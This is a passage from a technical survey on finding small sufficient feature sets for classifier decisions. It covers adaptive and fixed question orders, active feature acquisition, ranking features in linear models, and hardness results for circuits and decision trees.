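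A "yes" to question 1 reduces the product to 0, and a "no" reduces it to $2\times1=2$, so the expected reduction is 5, compared with 2.5 for question 2. A greedy rule picks the question with the largest expected reduction per unit of cost. Its expected cost is at most $\ln Q+1$ times the lowest possible, where $Q$ is the starting product, so the guarantee gets weaker as the weights get larger. Deshpande and colleagues' Adaptive Dual Greedy algorithm uses the same product but also lowers the effective cost of questions it has passed over, which reduces the factor to 3 for any weights. *Quickly Determining Who Won an Election* (2024) extends the factor of 3 to inputs with three possible values, so it would also cover forms that offer "yes", "no" and "partly".

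### Fixing the order in advance

These strategies are adaptive, meaning the next question can depend on earlier answers. A fixed order is simpler, because the bank computes one list for everyone and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. Ghuge and colleagues proved that a fixed order can stay within a constant factor of the best adaptive strategy.

Their result also covers more than two labels when the labels are ranges of a single score, such as poor, fair, good and excellent. Let $W$ be the total weight of all the features, and suppose a label covers the scores from $a$ to $b$. The bank can stop with that label when

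$$\sum_{i\in R} w_iX_i\ \ge\ a\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i\in R} w_i(1-X_i)\ \ge\ W-b .$$

The "yes" answers so far then guarantee a score of at least $a$, and the "no" answers rule out a score above $b$. For instance, if the weights add up to 10 and "good" means 5 to 7, the bank needs "yes" answers with a total weight of at least 5 and "no" answers with a total weight of at least 3.

Choosing an order is hard because the bank doesn't know which label it will end up proving. "Yes" weight comes fastest from heavy features that people usually have, and "no" weight from heavy features that they usually lack. Ghuge and colleagues therefore build one list for each kind of weight and interleave them in rounds, with budgets proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each round adds a batch from each list, dividing the cost equally between them.

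In any round, each batch has at most a 15% chance of collecting less of its kind of weight than the best adaptive strategy has collected by the same stage, so the chance that at least one batch falls short is at most 30%. If one does, the bank may have to run another round, which costs twice as much but again has at most a 30% chance of falling short. Since $2\times0.3$ is less than 1, the extra rounds increase the expected cost by at most a constant factor.

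The theorem doesn't give the constant, and following the proof gives one above 1,000. A constant that large is of little practical use. With equal costs, any order is within a factor of $n$ of the best, because a form that isn't already settled needs at least one question and never more than $n$. The experiments are better evidence. Ghuge and colleagues generated random problems with 100 to 1,000 features and divided each method's cost by the average hindsight cost, the same kind of figure as Tran and Fioretto's baseline.

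| Number of labels | Fixed order | Earlier adaptive method | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| 15 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.47 |

With two labels, the adaptive method with the factor of 3 needed about a fifth less testing than the fixed order, but it took over 100 times as long to run on large problems. With more labels, the fixed order needed less testing than the adaptive method that Ghuge and colleagues compared it with. The ratios fall as labels are added, probably because confirming that a score lies in a narrow range requires most of the tests, even when the answers are already known. The fixed order also doesn't depend on the boundaries between labels, so a bank that changes its approval threshold can keep the same order.

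### Allowing some errors

*Query strategies for priced information, revisited* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) contains the closest results for $\delta$ above 0. They apply to any function of independent fair coins, linear or not. The strategy uses each feature's influence, which is the probability that changing that answer alone would change the label. In the three-question example, question 1 has an influence of 0.75, because it matters unless both other answers are "yes". Questions 2 and 3 each have an influence of 0.25.

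The simpler of their two strategies asks the question with the highest influence per unit of cost, updates the influences after each answer, and stops when one label has probability at least $1-\delta$. This stopping rule is exactly the test for a core feature set. For a linear classifier with equal costs, the most influential feature also gives the lowest expected entropy, so MinDRel with exact probabilities would ask the same questions and stop at the same point. Blanc and colleagues' bound therefore applies to it too. The expected number of questions is at most

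$$\frac{\text{total influence}}{\delta}\times(\text{worst-case number for the best errorless strategy}).$$

For the example at $\delta=0.1$, this gives a bound of $12.5\times3=37.5$ questions, but the form has only three. The bound is informative only for long forms with low total influence.

For nonlinear classifiers, influence and entropy can favor different questions, sometimes to MinDRel's disadvantage. In the exclusive-or example with ten irrelevant features, the two relevant features have an influence of 1 and the others 0, so Blanc and colleagues' strategy asks about those two first. The entropy rule needs 5.3 questions on average. Influence is also easy to estimate by flipping one answer at a time in random completed forms, so a bank could use it with a neural network.

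Their main strategy is measured against the best strategy that is also allowed to make errors. It stops after a fixed number of questions, which is at most (total influence)/$\delta^2$ times the number that best strategy asks, and its error rate is on the order of $\delta$. This error rate is an average over everyone, so one person's label may be far less certain than another's.

Limiting the average error over all applicants, rather than the error for each one, can save many questions. Suppose a few answers settle the label for 95% of applicants, half of them approved and half rejected, and for everyone else the label depends on the majority of 101 further answers. A bank with an overall error limit of 5% could guess for that last group and be wrong for only 2.5% of all applicants. MinDRel at $\delta=0.05$ would have to ask members of the group dozens of questions. In *No Price Tags?*, Nadimpalli,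 Qiao and Rubinfeld (2025) studied a version where the costs are unknown in advance. They constructed a function on which a strategy that stops person by person costs roughly $\sqrt n$ times as much as the best strategy that knows the costs. They then replaced its stopping rule with one that can give up on rare, difficult cases. In the bank example, though, giving up means deciding one identifiable group's applications by coin toss, and requiring a core feature set for each person prevents that.

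None of these results bounds the entropy rule when features are correlated. That leaves only the trivial bound that, if the public features don't settle the label, every procedure needs at least one question and MinDRel uses at most $|S|$.

### The same-decision probability

Arthur Choi, Yexiang Xue and Adnan Darwiche proposed a similar stopping rule in 2012, well before the term "core feature set" existed. Their rule is for Bayesian classifiers, which calculate the probability of a class from whatever evidence is available and compare it with a threshold. Such a classifier can make a provisional decision $d(x_R)$ from the revealed features alone. The same-decision probability, as Choi and Van den Broeck (2018), in *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, define it, is the chance that this decision would survive the remaining evidence:

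$$\mathrm{SDP}=\Pr\big(f(X_U,x_R)=d(x_R)\mid x_R\big).$$

Here $f$ is the decision with every feature known. A high same-decision probability suggests stopping, and a low one suggests collecting more evidence. One way to choose what to collect is to find the features that would give the highest expected same-decision probability.

If the same-decision probability is at least $1-\delta$, the revealed features are a core feature set with $d(x_R)$ as the representative label. The converse can fail, because a core feature set may fix the opposite label. Choi and Van den Broeck describe a three-question quiz on a subject that only 10% of students are expected to master. The instructor passes anyone whose probability of having mastered it is at least 7%, so before the quiz every student provisionally passes. After all three questions, only 32% pass, so the same-decision probability with no answers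 revealed is 0.32. This low value suggests asking more questions, but "fail" has probability 0.68, so the empty set is already a core feature set at $\delta=0.32$. With two labels and $\delta$ below 0.5, a set is core exactly when its same-decision probability is at least $1-\delta$ or at most $\delta$.

Choi and Van den Broeck also prove that the probability of the more likely final label, averaged over everyone, never falls when more features are known. This result parallels the theorem about average entropy, but it concerns the quantity that $\delta$ limits. The features don't have to be independent, because a Bayesian network can represent correlations. The calculation can be slow because it requires first converting the network into a special kind of circuit.

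### Learning which question to ask

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of sequential choice dynamic feature selection, or active feature acquisition. Most of them want to predict the true outcome within a limited budget, and they train a program to choose the next feature. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, OracleImitator. The training records contain every feature and the correct outcome, so for any partly revealed record a "teacher" algorithm can rank the missing features by how much error would remain after adding each one. A small neural network, the "student", receives only the revealed features and learns to reproduce the teacher's ranking. At deployment, the student picks one feature at a time until the budget runs out.

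Meng and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, where it matched or outperformed earlier methods. On records of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, it achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of acquiring every feature. But it doesn't guarantee that the withheld features couldn't change the label, and it can't stop early, so a person whose label is already certain still provides more data if the budget allows. The teacher also evaluates one feature at a time, so, like MinDRel, it can't detect exclusive-or relationships.

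Other methods do learn when to stop. *Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calculates the course of action that minimizes the combined cost of prediction errors and data for each complete training record. Because this calculation uses the whole record, a student model trained to imitate the solution could learn choices that depend on data it doesn't have. The paper gives conditions under which the student still makes the best choice, roughly that the best action must beat the next best by more than the error that hindsight introduces. In a test on influenza monitoring with four optional groups of data, the method predicted the phase of an epidemic better than the adaptive methods closest to it in cost, and had a lower cost.

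Whether more certainty is worth further tests depends on the application. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) compares two stopping rules on the same hospital patients. The first rule stopped testing when the entropy of the diagnosis fell below a limit. It cost \$28.53 per patient and scored 0.189 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The second stopped when no remaining test was expected to be worth its price. It cost \$20.31 and scored 0.176. MinDRel is closer to the entropy rule, since it collects answers until the label is certain enough, however little each further answer is likely to help.

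*Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) comes closest to the aim of a core feature set, because its method tries to match the prediction an existing model would make with every feature. The method favors features that bring the prediction from partial information closer to the prediction from all features, and avoids those that leave similar models in disagreement. Its accuracy was competitive with other methods on tables and images, but it too has no bound on how often the final label differs from the full model's, or on how many features a person has to reveal.

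## Linear models with a known input: ranking features by their contribution

When explaining a finished decision, we already know the value of every feature. Subercaseaux and colleagues showed that if the classifier is linear and all its features are binary, finding the smallest set is then mostly a matter of sorting the features. Their classifier returns label 1 when the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is at least a threshold $t$, and label 0 otherwise. Each withheld feature is 0 or 1 with probability one half, independently of the others. The goal is to find the smallest probabilistic sufficient reason for the known input at a success level of $\tau$.

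### What a tiny failure probability can save

Their first example has 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. The input is all ones, so its total is 1,999 and its label is 1.

A set that guarantees this label must contain the first feature, since the others add up to at most 999. It must also contain 250 of the others to reach 1,250, which makes 251 features. Fixing only the first feature preserves the label almost as reliably, because the label then holds whenever at least 250 of the other 999 features are 1. On average 499.5 of them are, with a standard deviation of about 16, so fewer than 250 would be almost 16 standard deviations below the average. Subercaseaux and colleagues put the probability of keeping the label above 0.999999, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability below $10^{-54}$.

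The saving depends on the features being independent. If the 999 small features were always equal, they would all be 0 half the time, and fixing the first feature would preserve the label with probability only 0.5.

### The contribution score

The score of feature $i$ is

$$s_i = w_i\,(2x_i-1)\,(2f(x)-1).$$

Each bracket is either 1 or −1, so the score is the feature's weight, possibly with its sign flipped. It is positive if the feature's actual value pushes the total towards the label the model gave, and negative if it pushes the other way.

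The score is also the cost of changing the feature. The known input has a margin, which is the distance between its total and the threshold. Each withheld feature that comes out different from its value in $x$ uses up $s_i$ of this margin, or adds to the margin if $s_i$ is negative. The label survives as long as the changes cost no more than the margin in total. (For label 0 they must cost strictly less, because a total equal to the threshold gives label 1.)

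Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the label is 1 and the margin is 1. The feature scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing features in descending order of score gives these probabilities of keeping the label.

| Features fixed | Score of the last one added | Probability |
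|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1/4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |

With features 1 and 3 fixed, only a change in feature 4 can flip the label. It reduces the margin by 2, which is enough to flip the label, but a change in feature 2 or feature 5 adds 1 back, which is enough to prevent the flip. The label therefore flips only if feature 4 changes and the other two don't, which has probability 1/8. At $\tau=0.8$ the smallest set is {1, 3}. At $\tau=0.9$ it is {1, 3, 4}, which is already a pure set.

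### Why sorting finds the smallest set

Suppose a set contains feature $i$ but not feature $j$, and $j$ has the higher score. Exchanging them fixes $j$ and withholds $i$. Half the time, the withheld feature keeps its original value, and the exchange makes no difference. Otherwise its value changes, which reduces the label's margin by $s_i$ instead of $s_j$. The margin is never smaller after the exchange, so the exchange can't lower the probability of keeping the label. Repeated exchanges turn any set of $k$ features into the $k$ features with the highest scores, so no set of that size has a higher probability of keeping the label.

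Fixing features in ranked order also never lowers the probability. Features with positive scores come first, and fixing one rules out a change that could lower the margin. Once only features with negative scores remain, changing them can only raise the margin, so the probability is already 1. The smallest set therefore consists of the top-ranked features, taken in order until the probability reaches $\tau$.

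Fixing features in another order can still lower the probability. In the example, fixing only features 2 and 5 gives a probability of 1/8, lower than with no features fixed, because both count against the label and fixing them removes the chance that they change.

A core feature set may fix either label, so finding the smallest one requires applying the exchange argument in both directions. Among sets of $k$ features, the $k$ with the lowest scores give the opposite label its highest probability. In the example at $\delta=0.2$, fixing feature 2 alone gives label 0 a probability of 13/16, or about 0.81, so {2} is a core feature set for the wrong label, although no single feature is enough to fix the right one.

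A bank that is still collecting a person's answers can't use this ranking. It knows the weights in advance, but the sign of each score depends on the person's answer and on the final label.

### Why the exact probability is hard to compute

To find where the ranking reaches $\tau$, a program needs the probability for each list. It must count the combinations of changed features that together lower the score by no more than the margin, which is the same as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this count is #P-complete for linear models. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and researchers widely believe that the hardest of them, the #P-complete problems, have no fast exact algorithm.

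Subercaseaux and colleagues showed that the size of the smallest set is just as hard to compute. With $d$ features, the empty set qualifies exactly when at least $\tau 2^d$ of the $2^d$ possible inputs have the label. A program that could find the smallest size for every $\tau$ could therefore count those inputs exactly by trying different values of $\tau$.

The difficulty comes from demanding full precision when probabilities can differ by as little as $2^{-d}$. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that a customer who asks for a reason at the 0.95 level would hardly mind one that holds for 94.9997% of applicants. They therefore accept a set if it is the smallest for some level between $\tau-\varepsilon$ and $\tau+\varepsilon$.

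### A binary search with a random target

Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw a target $\tau^*$ uniformly at random between $\tau-\varepsilon$ and $\tau+\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the scores and sort the features from highest to lowest.
3. Fix the top half of the ranking, fill in the other features at random many times, and record how often the label stays the same.
4. If this share is at least $\tau^*$, continue with shorter lists. Otherwise continue with longer ones. Halve the range of possible lengths each time until one is left.

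The halving is safe because the exact probability never falls along this ranking. The theorem states that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-\gamma$ and takes time proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, call this the main positive result so far on finding small probabilistic explanations.

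A random target is unlikely to be so close to a set's probability of keeping the label that sampling can't tell which is larger. If $\tau$ is 0.95 and the top 20 features keep the label with a probability one part in a trillion lower, no practical number of samples could show the difference. A target drawn from an interval of width $2\varepsilon$ has at most an $h/\varepsilon$ chance of falling within $h$ of any given probability. The proof sets $h=\varepsilon\gamma/\log d$, so the chance of falling that close is at most $\gamma/\log d$ for each set, and about $\gamma$ over the roughly $\log d$ sets the search tests. Otherwise, estimates accurate to within $h$ are enough to tell whether each set meets the target.

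This sum assumes that the tested sets were chosen before the target, but the search picks them by comparing estimates with the target. If the probabilities of many lists lie in the interval, the target will often be close to one of them. This has little effect on the result, because as long as every estimate is accurate to within $h$, the returned list keeps the label with probability at least $\tau^*-h$, and the list one feature shorter keeps it with probability below $\tau^*+h$.

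### What the search costs

The number of samples in each step is

$$M=\frac{(\log d)^2}{2\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{2\log d}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $d=500$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this is between 100 and 300 million samples, depending on the base of the logarithms. The search takes up to nine steps, and each sample requires summing up to 500 weights, so one explanation can take around a trillion additions. The proof allows a failure probability of $3\gamma$, so keeping it to 1% takes about nine times as many samples. Subercaseaux and colleagues say these settings require a lot of computation.

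Most of these samples are needed because the precision $h$ is about 0.0001 here, even though the user tolerates an error of 0.1. A fixed target needs far fewer. Suppose the search aims at $\tau-\varepsilon/2$ and each estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$. The returned list then keeps the label with probability at least $\tau-\varepsilon$. The list one feature shorter has a probability below $\tau$, and since it is the best of its size, no smaller set reaches $\tau$ either. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes only about 1,500 samples per step for the same $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. A model owner who must not overstate the probability can aim at $\tau+\varepsilon/2$ instead. With a fixed target, however, if several lists in a row have almost the same probability, close to the target, the search can stop at any of them and return more features than that probability requires.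 The random target usually prevents this.

Barceló and colleagues showed that if the weights are small whole numbers, a program can calculate the probability exactly, without sampling. It keeps a table of how likely each total is and updates it for one withheld feature at a time. If the 500 weights are whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, there are at most about 500,000 possible totals, so going through all the features takes about 250 million additions. If the program starts from the bottom of the ranking, this single pass gives the probability of every list.

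Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, suggest rounding a model's coefficients to make such calculations possible. The answer is then exact for the rounded model, which may label inputs close to the threshold differently from the original model.

Barceló and colleagues also proved that, for weights of any size, a fast algorithm that uses no randomness can approximate the count to within a chosen percentage. Such an algorithm is useful when $\delta$ is so small that random samples would almost never contain a failure.

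### A slightly higher τ can need many more features

Accepting a small error in $\tau$ can lead to a large error in the size of the set. Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 10,000, 10,000 features with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 14,936. The input is again all ones. The model gives the input's label only if the heavy feature and at least 4,936 of the others are 1.

| Success level τ | Features in the smallest set |
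|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 104 |
| 1 | 4,937 |

Raising $\tau$ from 0.90 to 0.95 multiplies the size by 37. Each of the small features has little effect on the probability, because thousands of others are still random. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that such jumps can happen around any $\tau$ below 1. However small the increase in $\tau$, there are linear models whose smallest set grows by a factor that increases almost as fast as $\sqrt d$.

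An explanation at a single level can therefore mislead people about how much the decision depended on the other features. A bank that reports only the set for 0.90 would tell this applicant that one feature explains the result. The program could instead report the size of the set at several levels, since the same ranking works for all of them.

### When features have different probabilities

The exchange argument works only if every withheld feature has the same chance of changing. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose total is at least 4, with a weight of 3 for having a bank account and 2 for owning a home. Among all applicants, 99% have an account and 50% own a home. For an applicant with both, the account has the higher score, but fixing it gives an approval probability of only 0.5, because the home is still uncertain. Fixing the home instead gives 0.99. At $\tau=0.9$ the home is therefore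 enough, but the ranking adds the account first and ends up including both.

Multiplying each score by the chance that the feature changes would solve the problem in this example, but it fails in others. Suppose the margin is 5, feature A lowers it by 10 when it changes, which happens 10% of the time, and feature B lowers it by 3 when it changes, which happens 50% of the time. B has the larger average reduction, 1.5 against 1. But fixing A guarantees the label, because a change in B alone can't overturn it. Fixing B preserves the label with a probability of only 0.9.

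Subercaseaux and colleagues say that the ranking also works if every feature has the same probability of being 1. That is true when the input is all ones or all zeros, but the ranking can fail when the input is mixed. If each feature has a 99% chance of being 1, a feature that is 1 in the input rarely changes when it isn't fixed, while one that is 0 nearly always does. With weights (3, −2), a threshold of 2 and the input (1, 0), the first feature has the higher score, but fixing it preserves label 1 with a probability of only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for fixing the second.

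They leave open whether a fast algorithm exists for features with different probabilities, and expect that it would need new techniques.

### Dropping one feature at a time

In a linear model with independent yes-or-no features, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. This guarantee from the first section holds whatever the features' probabilities are.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose $R$ is locally minimal but some smaller set inside it also qualifies. Let $R^*$ be the largest such set, and take any feature in $R$ but not in $R^*$.

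- If its score is positive or zero, adding it to $R^*$ can't lower the probability, so the enlarged set qualifies too. This set is either $R$ with one feature missing, which contradicts local minimality, or a larger qualifying set inside $R$ than $R^*$, which was supposed to be the largest.
- If its score is negative, removing it from $R$ can't lower the probability. The set that remains qualifies, so $R$ was not locally minimal.

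Deleting features one at a time until no more can be removed therefore gives a subset-minimal set. In the bank-account example, this leaves only the home feature, whichever feature the program tries first. The program still has to estimate the probabilities, and Subercaseaux and colleagues suggest using the sampling methods that Izza and colleagues developed for locally minimal sets.

The size of the result still depends on the order of removal, as it did for the decision tree in the first section. For example, the three-question classifier from the previous section outputs 1 when $2X_1+X_2+X_3\ge2$. If all three answers are "yes" and $\tau=1$, a program that drops question 1 first has to keep questions 2 and 3, although question 1 alone would have been enough. Trying to drop the lowest-scoring features first avoids this.

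### Features with more than two values

The algorithm covers only yes-or-no features. A feature such as income can change by any amount, so a single score no longer describes the effect of changing it, and the exchange argument fails for $\tau$ below 1.

For $\tau=1$, only the worst possible change matters, so ranking still works. In the loan model from the first section, user B has a job value of −0.9, a location of 1.0 and an income of 0.9. The score is −0.95, so the model rejects the application. Changing the location could raise the score by at most 1.0, and changing the income could raise it by at most 0.05. Location therefore ranks first, and fixing it alone is enough to guarantee the rejection.

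Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz proved that this method also finds the smallest pure set for generalized additive models, a broader family. These models add up a separate function of each feature, such as a curve that rises with income and then levels off. If the functions are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces, a program can calculate each one's highest and lowest values directly, and the whole method takes time proportional to the size of the model. If they are neural networks, finding those values is a hard problem. Computing exact probabilities below certainty remains #P-complete throughout the family, although rounding the coefficients helps when each feature has only a few possible values.

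Naive Bayes classifiers multiply together a probability from each feature, so taking logarithms makes them additive. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) gives an algorithm that finds locally minimal sets for these classifiers and runs in polynomial time if the numbers involved are small. In the paper's experiments, the sets were short and their probabilities high. The proof that locally minimal sets are subset-minimal covers only two-valued features, so when features have more values, a locally minimal set might still contain a smaller qualifying set.

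## Circuits and decision trees: why the smallest set is hard to find

Linear models with independent, evenly distributed yes-or-no features are easy to explain because one ranking of the features works for sets of every size. Most classifiers have no such ranking, since the value of fixing one feature can depend on which others are in the set. Wäldchen and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the smallest set for Boolean circuits, which combine yes-or-no features with AND, OR and NOT. A program can quickly turn any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network with the same outputs, so the search is at least as hard for neural networks as for circuits.

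The problem can be stated as a yes-or-no question: given a circuit, a full input and a number $k$, is there a set of at most $k$ features that preserves the circuit's label with probability at least $\tau$ when the other features are set by independent fair coin flips?

### Choosing a set and checking it

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is a proof, and a program can check it by evaluating the formula once. Most researchers believe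 P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it, so many hardness theorems include the condition "unless P = NP".

PP contains majority problems, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. One assignment proves very little about this, because the count can be so close to half that a single assignment out of $2^d$ decides the answer. In the class NP^PP, every "yes" still has a short proof, but the program that checks it can get answers to PP problems in one step from an imaginary subroutine called an oracle.

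Wäldchen and colleagues proved that their question is NP^PP-complete for every $\tau$ that is at least 1/2 and below 1, meaning that it belongs to the class NP^PP and is as hard as any problem in it. The NP part comes from choosing the set and the PP part from checking it. With 50 features and $k=10$, there are about 10 billion sets to choose from, and each leaves 40 features free, which gives about a trillion completions to count. The theorem leaves out $\tau=1$ because no counting is needed there, since a single completion with the wrong label rules a set out.

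### How a choice of features can represent an assignment

The proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the standard complete problem for NP^PP. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for a formula's first $k$ variables makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the rest. Some planning problems have the same form, with decisions first and chance events after.

In E-MAJ-SAT the solver picks values for $k$ of the variables, whereas in the feature problem the input already contains the values and the solver picks only which features to fix. To turn a choice of values into a choice of features, Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the $k$ variables two copies, $u_i$ and $v_i$, with $u_i=0$ and $v_i=1$ in the input. Fixing $u_i$ then represents setting the variable to 0, and fixing $v_i$ represents setting it to 1.

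The copies have to agree for this to work, so the new circuit computes

$$\Phi(u,r)\ \oplus\ \big(t\ \wedge\ (u\neq v)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the original formula, $r$ stands for its other variables, $t$ is an extra coin and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. If any pair of copies disagrees, the coin decides whether to flip the output, so the output is 1 exactly half the time. If all pairs agree, the output is that of $\Phi$. Suppose the solver fixes one copy from each pair. The free copies all match with probability $2^{-k}$, so the output is 1 with probability

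$$\tfrac12+2^{-k}\big(p-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that $\Phi$ is true for the chosen values. This is above 1/2 exactly when $p$ is. Fixing both copies of a variable doesn't help the solver, because they then always disagree and the probability stays at 1/2. Fixing neither gives an average over the two values, and one of them must do at least as well as the average.

The proof must also move the threshold from 1/2 to $\tau$, so it adds random bits that turn the output to 1 with a suitable probability. It must then prevent the solver from using its $k$ features on other parts of the circuit. For each of the $k$ features the solver is supposed to choose from, the final circuit adds a partner and a condition that fails a quarter of the time unless the solver fixes one of the two. If the solver fixes neither feature in three of these pairs, the probability falls to at most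 $(3/4)^3\approx0.42$, which is below every $\tau$ in the theorem. The solver can therefore use at most two features elsewhere. The circuit replaces each of its other variables with the exclusive-or of three copies, which stays random even if the solver fixes two of them.

### A small error in the probability

In the formula above, with $k=20$, the answer to E-MAJ-SAT changes the probability by less than one in two million, which is too little to matter in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduced a gap $\gamma$. The program must answer "yes" if some set of size $k$ reaches $\tau$ and "no" if none reaches $\tau-\gamma$. If the best set falls between these two thresholds, either answer is acceptable.

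With a gap of $\gamma$, a program can check a set by sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random completions give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the test can make errors as rare as needed. For $\gamma=0.05$ this is 879 completions, however many features there are. But there are still as many sets to check as before. To be 95% sure that the results for all sets of 10 features out of 50 are right, the program needs about 21,000 completions per set, or more than 200 trillion runs of the circuit in total.

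Even approximating the smallest set is hard. Returning all $d$ features gives a set at most $d$ times as large as the smallest nonempty one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$, even with the gap. For $d=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this factor is about 500.

The proof encodes a SAT problem in a classifier. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and $\tau=0.95$. The classifier has nine features for each variable and treats the variable as true only if all nine are 1. It outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all 10,000 features in a separate block are 1. The input is all ones.

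A variable is almost always false when its nine features are free, and true when all nine are fixed. Choosing which features to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing at most 180 features is enough to keep label 1 with probability 0.95. If none does, only the block can produce label 1, and leaving even one of its features free halves the probability of that label, so the smallest set has 10,000 features. An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would solve SAT. The block can also be much larger relative to the formula than in this example.

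The theorem is about sets that preserve the model's own label. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the empty set already fixes label 0 with near certainty, so it is a core feature set. The proof therefore doesn't show that the smallest core feature set is hard to approximate. Wäldchen and colleagues also stress that their results describe the worst case. Many NP-hard problems can be solved in practice, but the researchers expect that anything better than a heuristic will require restrictions on the classifier.

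### Decision trees

Decision trees are one such restriction, and they make it easy to check a set. Each path from the root to a leaf requires certain features to have certain values. The program skips the paths that contradict a fixed value. A remaining path that tests $m$ withheld yes-or-no features has probability $2^{-m}$. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in the original prediction gives the exact probability that the prediction stays the same. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

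Finding the smallest set is still hard. Barceló and colleagues had already proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest pure set for a decision tree. Arenas and colleagues extended this result to every fixed $\tau$ above 0. In *Inapproximability of Sufficient Reasons for Decision Trees* (2023), Alexander Kozachinskiy then showed that even approximating the smallest size is hard.

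A subset-minimal set is an easier goal, and for $\tau=1$ a program can find one by freeing features one at a time, as verifiers do for neural networks. This works because adding features to a pure set leaves it pure, so removing single features in turn can reach any smaller pure set inside the current one.

For $\tau$ below 1, fixing another feature can lower the probability, as the section on entropy showed. Removing features one at a time may therefore produce sets that fall below $\tau$ before reaching a smaller set that meets it. Arenas and colleagues show this with the three-feature tree from the first section. A larger version has ten features and outputs 0 if exactly one feature is 0, and 1 otherwise. A tree with 55 tests can compute this function. When the input is all ones, freeing $j$ features keeps its label with probability $1-j/2^j$.

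| Features freed | Probability of keeping label 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.844 |
| 9 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.990 |

At $\tau=0.99$, only the full set and the empty set qualify. A program that frees one feature at a time stops immediately and returns all ten features, although none are needed.

In this example, testing the empty set as well would be easy, but in general the right group to free could be any of exponentially many. Arenas and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether freeing some group of fixed features would leave the probability at least as high as before. A fast algorithm for finding subset-minimal sets could be used to decide this, so none exists unless P = NP. Their theorem takes $\tau$ as part of the problem's input, so by itself it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for a particular value such as 0.95.

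They also found two kinds of tree for which the search is easy. The first is a monotone tree, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive label negative. If the label is positive, fixing a feature at 1 can't lower its probability and fixing one at 0 can't raise it. Deletion worked for linear models because of this property, which also lets a program find a subset-minimal set for a monotone tree in polynomial time. The second is a tree whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree. For these trees, a program can find even the smallest set in polynomial time.

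### Freeing one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues accept sets that are only locally minimal. Their procedure also tries each feature once, starting with all features fixed or with a pure set, but it frees a feature whenever the estimated probability of the label stays at $\tau$ or above. It works for any classifier whose probabilities a program can estimate, and with $m$ features it takes $m$ estimates instead of up to $2^m$. Izza and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the probability. The first samples random completions, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. The second translates the classifier into a logical formula and runs an approximate counter, a program that estimates how many completions keep the label. The counter is accurate to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ but usually takes longer than sampling.

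Each of the $m$ estimates fails with probability at most $\eta/m$, so with probability at least $1-\eta$, the returned set keeps the label with probability at least $\tau-\varepsilon$. For 20 features, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.05$, sampling takes about 33,400 completions per estimate, or about 670,000 in all.

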